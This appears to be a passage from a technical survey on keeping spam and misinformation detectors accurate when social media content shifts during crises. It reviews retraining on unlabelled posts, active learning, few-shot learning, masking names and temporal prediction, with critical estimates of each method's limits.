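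Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Features Based Real-time Detection of Drifted Twitter Spam*, applied this measure to two million tweets with links, collected over ten consecutive days. They tracked twelve features, such as account age and the number of hashtags. Between the first two days, the divergence in account age was 0.36 for spam and 0.04 for other tweets. They suggest this is because spammers kept opening new accounts to replace blocked ones.

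They could see this difference because they already knew which tweets were spam. A platform monitoring unlabelled posts would probably miss it. Suppose that 5% of tweets are spam, the rate that Chen and colleagues cite, and that new accounts' share of spam rises from 20% to 50% while their share of other tweets stays at 20%. New accounts' share of all tweets then rises only from 20% to 21.5%, a divergence of 0.0007. But if thousands of ordinary people join to look for relatives after an earthquake, the divergence will be large even if spam hasn't changed. A large divergence therefore shows that the mix of posts has changed, but not whether the detector's errors have changed.

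*Drifted Twitter Spam Classification Using Multiscale Detection Test on K-L Divergence* (2019) goes further by using a statistical test on the divergence to locate the change, then retraining the classifier. Like Chen and colleagues' work, it concerns spam rather than misinformation.

### Retraining on fresh spam

In the ten-day data, a random forest trained on the first day's tweets found 90% of that day's spam but only about 40% of the spam on the ninth day. Chen and colleagues call this "Twitter spam drift". Their remedy, Lfun ("learning from unlabelled tweets"), works in four steps:

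1. Train a random forest on old labelled tweets.
2. Run it on new, unlabelled tweets, and add those it classifies as spam to the training data.
3. Retrain the forest, and have people label 100 new tweets picked at random from those that it scores between 0.4 and 0.7, where most of its mistakes occur.
4. Add these labels and retrain once more.

Lfun raised recall to over 90% on the ninth day. However, each day's data contained equal numbers of spam and other tweets, and the recall and F1 together imply many more false alarms. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the first two.

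| Ninth day | Original forest | With Lfun |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 35% |
| Precision if 5% of tweets are spam | 28% | 12% |

By this estimate, Lfun flagged about a third of legitimate tweets as spam. Step 2 adds only spam to the training data, which makes the forest more likely to classify any tweet as spam. Chen and colleagues don't compare Lfun with the original forest at a lower threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising new kinds of spam.

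They add only spam because other tweets hardly changed during those ten days. Assuming the same in a crisis would be a mistake, because ordinary people's posts may change most then.

The test limited the number of new labels to 100 but did not reproduce the delay in getting them. The labels came from a security company's database of dangerous links. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that more than 90% of victims may visit a new spam link before a blocklist includes it.

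Updating the training data isn't always enough, because the features can also become outdated. *Hunting for Spammers* warns that a fixed list of spam words is of little use outside the period it came from, and recommends updating it as spammers change their wording.

### Choosing which posts to label

If 5% of tweets are spam, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five spam tweets to learn from. In active learning, the program selects which posts people label, to make better use of their time. Lfun's third step is a simple version of active learning.

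Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Evolution*, apply active learning to misinformation in two stages. They first use a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, add up its distances from all the posts labelled during earlier events, and choose the posts with the largest totals. If the earlier events were elections, a post about a dam will probably rank above one about a recount. They then use the predictions of a large language model and a smaller one to find posts whose labels are uncertain.

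The first stage could waste labelling effort. Ten copies of one new rumour are all equally far from the old posts, so people might have to label all ten. Gibberish may also rank high.

Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on PHEME and Twitter16. Their test is more realistic than most because it takes events in chronological order and labels only some of each event's posts. But the program chooses these posts from all the posts about an event at once, including those written after the first hour, and the labels come from later checks.

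Active learning doesn't always help. In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), none of the strategies tested improved a neural network used to find tweets about events in people's working lives.

Several other projects use active learning to help emergency services find relevant posts, which is easier than judging whether they are true. In *Rapid relevance classification of social media posts in disasters and emergencies*, Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter (2020) combine active learning with methods that update a classifier as new labels arrive. In *Batch-based active learning*, Pohl, Bouchachia and Hellwagner choose posts to label from a fast stream, one batch at a time.

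### Learning from ten examples

Few-shot learning trains a model in advance so that it can learn to recognize something new from only a few examples. *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events* (Kruspe, 2019) uses it to find tweets about a particular disaster. One of the paper's methods, a prototypical network, is trained on many past events to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, with similar lists for tweets about the same event. For a new event, the program averages the lists for a few example tweets about it and, separately, for a few unrelated tweets, then assigns each new tweet to the nearer average.

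Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for the earthquake and (1, 1) for other subjects. A new tweet at (3, 2) is 1.4 away from the earthquake average and 2.2 away from the other, so the program classifies it as about the earthquake. It doesn't have to retrain anything, which removes one step from the timeline.

Kruspe's method reached an F1 of 0.9 at separating tweets about an event from random other tweets when it had ten examples. It was no better than guessing when it had one example of each kind, though a variant that needed no unrelated tweets still gave useful results. She picked the examples at random from each event's tweets instead of taking the earliest, so the test didn't reproduce the conditions of the first hour.

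The method is unlikely to work as well for judging truth. "The dam has burst" and "The dam has not burst" will probably have similar lists of numbers, although only one is true. False claims about a dam, a looter and a missing ship have little in common, so the average of their lists would not represent much.

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *MetaAdapt*, did test few-shot learning on misinformation, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their method uses a large set of older labelled news and just ten true and ten false examples about the new subject. It repeats these steps:

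1. Take several batches of old news and train a trial copy of the model on each.
2. Test each copy on the 20 new examples, and calculate how to change the original model so that such copies would make fewer errors.
3. Compare that change with the change made by training on the batch. Give the batch more weight if the two point in similar directions.
4. Update the original model using the weighted changes.

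MetaAdapt lets the model learn most from the old news that helps with the new subject. Yue and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods and much larger language models such as LLaMA, though the language models of 2026 are far stronger.

Finding even ten false examples can be slow. If 2% of posts are false, people would have to check about 500 random posts to find ten, which takes almost 17 hours of work at two minutes each. The examples must also have reliable labels, so the method suits the first days of an epidemic better than the first hour after an earthquake.

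### Hiding names

Other methods need no labels from the new event, because developers apply them beforehand. One is to keep a classifier from relying on names, since a name's association with false claims can change quickly.

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, compared several ways of hiding names. One replaced people's names with their roles, so that "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 both became "President of the United States". They trained BERT on three older collections and tested it on posts about COVID-19. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

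| Training data | Names kept | All names deleted | People replaced by roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked headlines, 2007–2015 | 53.0% | 66.4% | 68.9% |
| Articles on the 2016 US election | 48.1% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Celebrity news, mostly 2016–2017 | 58.3% | 76.3% | 72.4% |

Deleting names helped in all three cases, but it lowered accuracy from 66% to 59% when the model trained on headlines judged celebrity news. The experiment reproduces the complete lack of labels at the start of a crisis, but the collections used for training and testing differ in more than their dates.

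Zhu and colleagues leave the names in the text but train a second model that sees only the names. During training, they combine the two outputs, giving the detector a weight of 0.8 and the names model 0.2. If the names model has already learned to associate "Donald Trump" with true posts, the combined prediction improves less when the detector learns it too. After training, they discard the names model and use the detector alone.

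On Weibo posts from 2018, this raised BERT's F1 for fake posts only from 0.62 to 0.63. Zhu and colleagues also tested five detectors on ten months of data from a working system, with 774 fake items and 30,977 real ones. F1 for fake items rose by 1% to 6% relative to each detector's earlier score, but business rules prevented them from publishing the actual scores. This is better evidence than most because fake items were rare, as they are in practice. However, the gain was small, and the test covered an ordinary period, not a sudden crisis.

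In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022) used a classifier to sort general crisis tweets into types such as requests for rescue. When they hid names, places, dates and similar details in the tweets, F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.31 on new events but fell from 0.53 to 0.48 on familiar ones. Details that mislead a classifier in a new crisis can help it in a familiar one, so a platform might keep both versions of the classifier and switch between them.

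### Predicting how news will change

MISDER, a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues, is designed to predict how the relation between posts and labels will change. It trains a BERT-based detector on all the old data, then divides the data into periods of three months or a year and learns a small table of numbers for each period, while leaving the rest of the detector unchanged. The detector takes this table as input along with each post, so the same post can get different scores in different periods. Another model learns how the tables change over time and predicts the table for the next period.

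The table shows macro F1 for BERT alone and for the best of MISDER's three versions, all trained on older news and tested on news from 2018.

| | BERT alone | MISDER |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| GossipCop | 78.3% | 80.0% |

Three-month periods worked better than whole years, but some had very little data. GossipCop had 12 articles for summer 2010 and 1,700 for winter 2017.

Wang and colleagues tested MISDER on misinformation and trained it only on older news, but they used labelled news from 2018 to decide when to stop training. A platform would have no such labels at the start of a crisis. The test also didn't involve a sudden event. MISDER can extend a gradual trend, such as growing coverage of a politician, but it can't predict from the previous year's news what people will write after an earthquake.

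*E-CaTCH* (Mousavi, Abdollahinejad and colleagues, 2025) works on a shorter timescale. It groups similar posts into events and tracks how each event changes over overlapping periods. But it classifies a whole event at the end of this sequence, so it isn't designed to assess the first post.

### How a quick update can do harm

A detector that learns from its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes. In the earlier example of an epidemic, an unchanged filter gives posts containing "mask" an 82% probability of being spam, although 900 of the 940 posts are legitimate. If engineers used Lfun's second step, all 940 would enter the training data as spam, and the filter would become even more confident that the word indicates spam. The people who label the 100 uncertain posts might never see these posts, because 82% is above the range Lfun uses to select posts for labeling.

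Human labels can be wrong too, especially when early reports are mistaken or official advice changes. Engineers should record when and why someone gave each label, so that they can remove it and retrain the detector if it proves wrong.

Users' reactions arrive sooner than expert verdicts. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) proposes learning from such signals when labelled data is scarce. But a group of coordinated accounts could report a true evacuation warning as false, and a detector that learned from the reports would suppress similar warnings. Attackers could also exploit active learning, in which people label posts the detector is uncertain about. If attackers wrote 900 of 1,000 uncertain posts and people labelled 100 of them, about 90 of the labelled posts would be theirs. Platforms can reduce this risk by limiting how many labels go to one group of similar posts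 or accounts.

A model trained mainly on new posts may also stop recognising old patterns, which matters because old hoaxes often return. Zhou and colleagues store labelled examples from past events and mix some into later training of the smaller model. For the large language model, they add a separate set of weights for each new event and freeze the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, plan to drop very old spam because they worry it will become useless for training. A platform could keep old examples for testing even after it stops training on them, and reject any updated model that no longer catches familiar hoaxes.

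### Acting without a quick verdict

Some designs avoid having to decide within minutes whether a claim is true. The simplest lets the detector abstain when its score is neither high nor low. But detectors can give unfamiliar posts high or low scores that are wrong, so they should also abstain when a post is very different from their training data. They could measure this difference with distances like those Zhou and colleagues use to choose posts for labelling.

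Abstaining helps only if the platform has a plan for the posts the detector sets aside. If a detector abstains on 10,000 posts an hour and 20 reviewers can each check 30 in that time, they will see 6% of the posts. Grouping near-copies lets one decision cover hundreds of posts, although reviewers must watch for copies whose small changes alter the meaning. The platform can then rank the groups by how many people are likely to see them, so that reviewers check a fake video with 700,000 views before posts that nobody reads.

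While the detector is being updated, the platform can slow a post's spread, for example by not recommending it to strangers or by asking people to open a link before sharing it. On the estimated curve, a restriction that starts after 20 minutes can affect up to 73% of a typical post's first-day views, whereas the updated detector in the timeline could affect only 39%.

The actual reduction would be smaller, because followers would still see the post. *Cascades* (2017) found that 32% of the tweets people saw in their home timelines were reposts of tweets by accounts they didn't follow. Blocking reposts would therefore have prevented at most about a third of those views on average, though more for posts that spread mainly through reposts. Platforms have more control when their feeds recommend many posts from strangers.

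Slowing the spread of a true post does less damage than deleting it, but the damage can still be serious. A true warning that a dam has burst, for example, can't wait an hour for a reviewer. Platforms could make such restrictions expire after half an hour unless a reviewer renews them, and have reviewers check possible warnings of immediate danger before less urgent posts, such as false rumours about celebrities.
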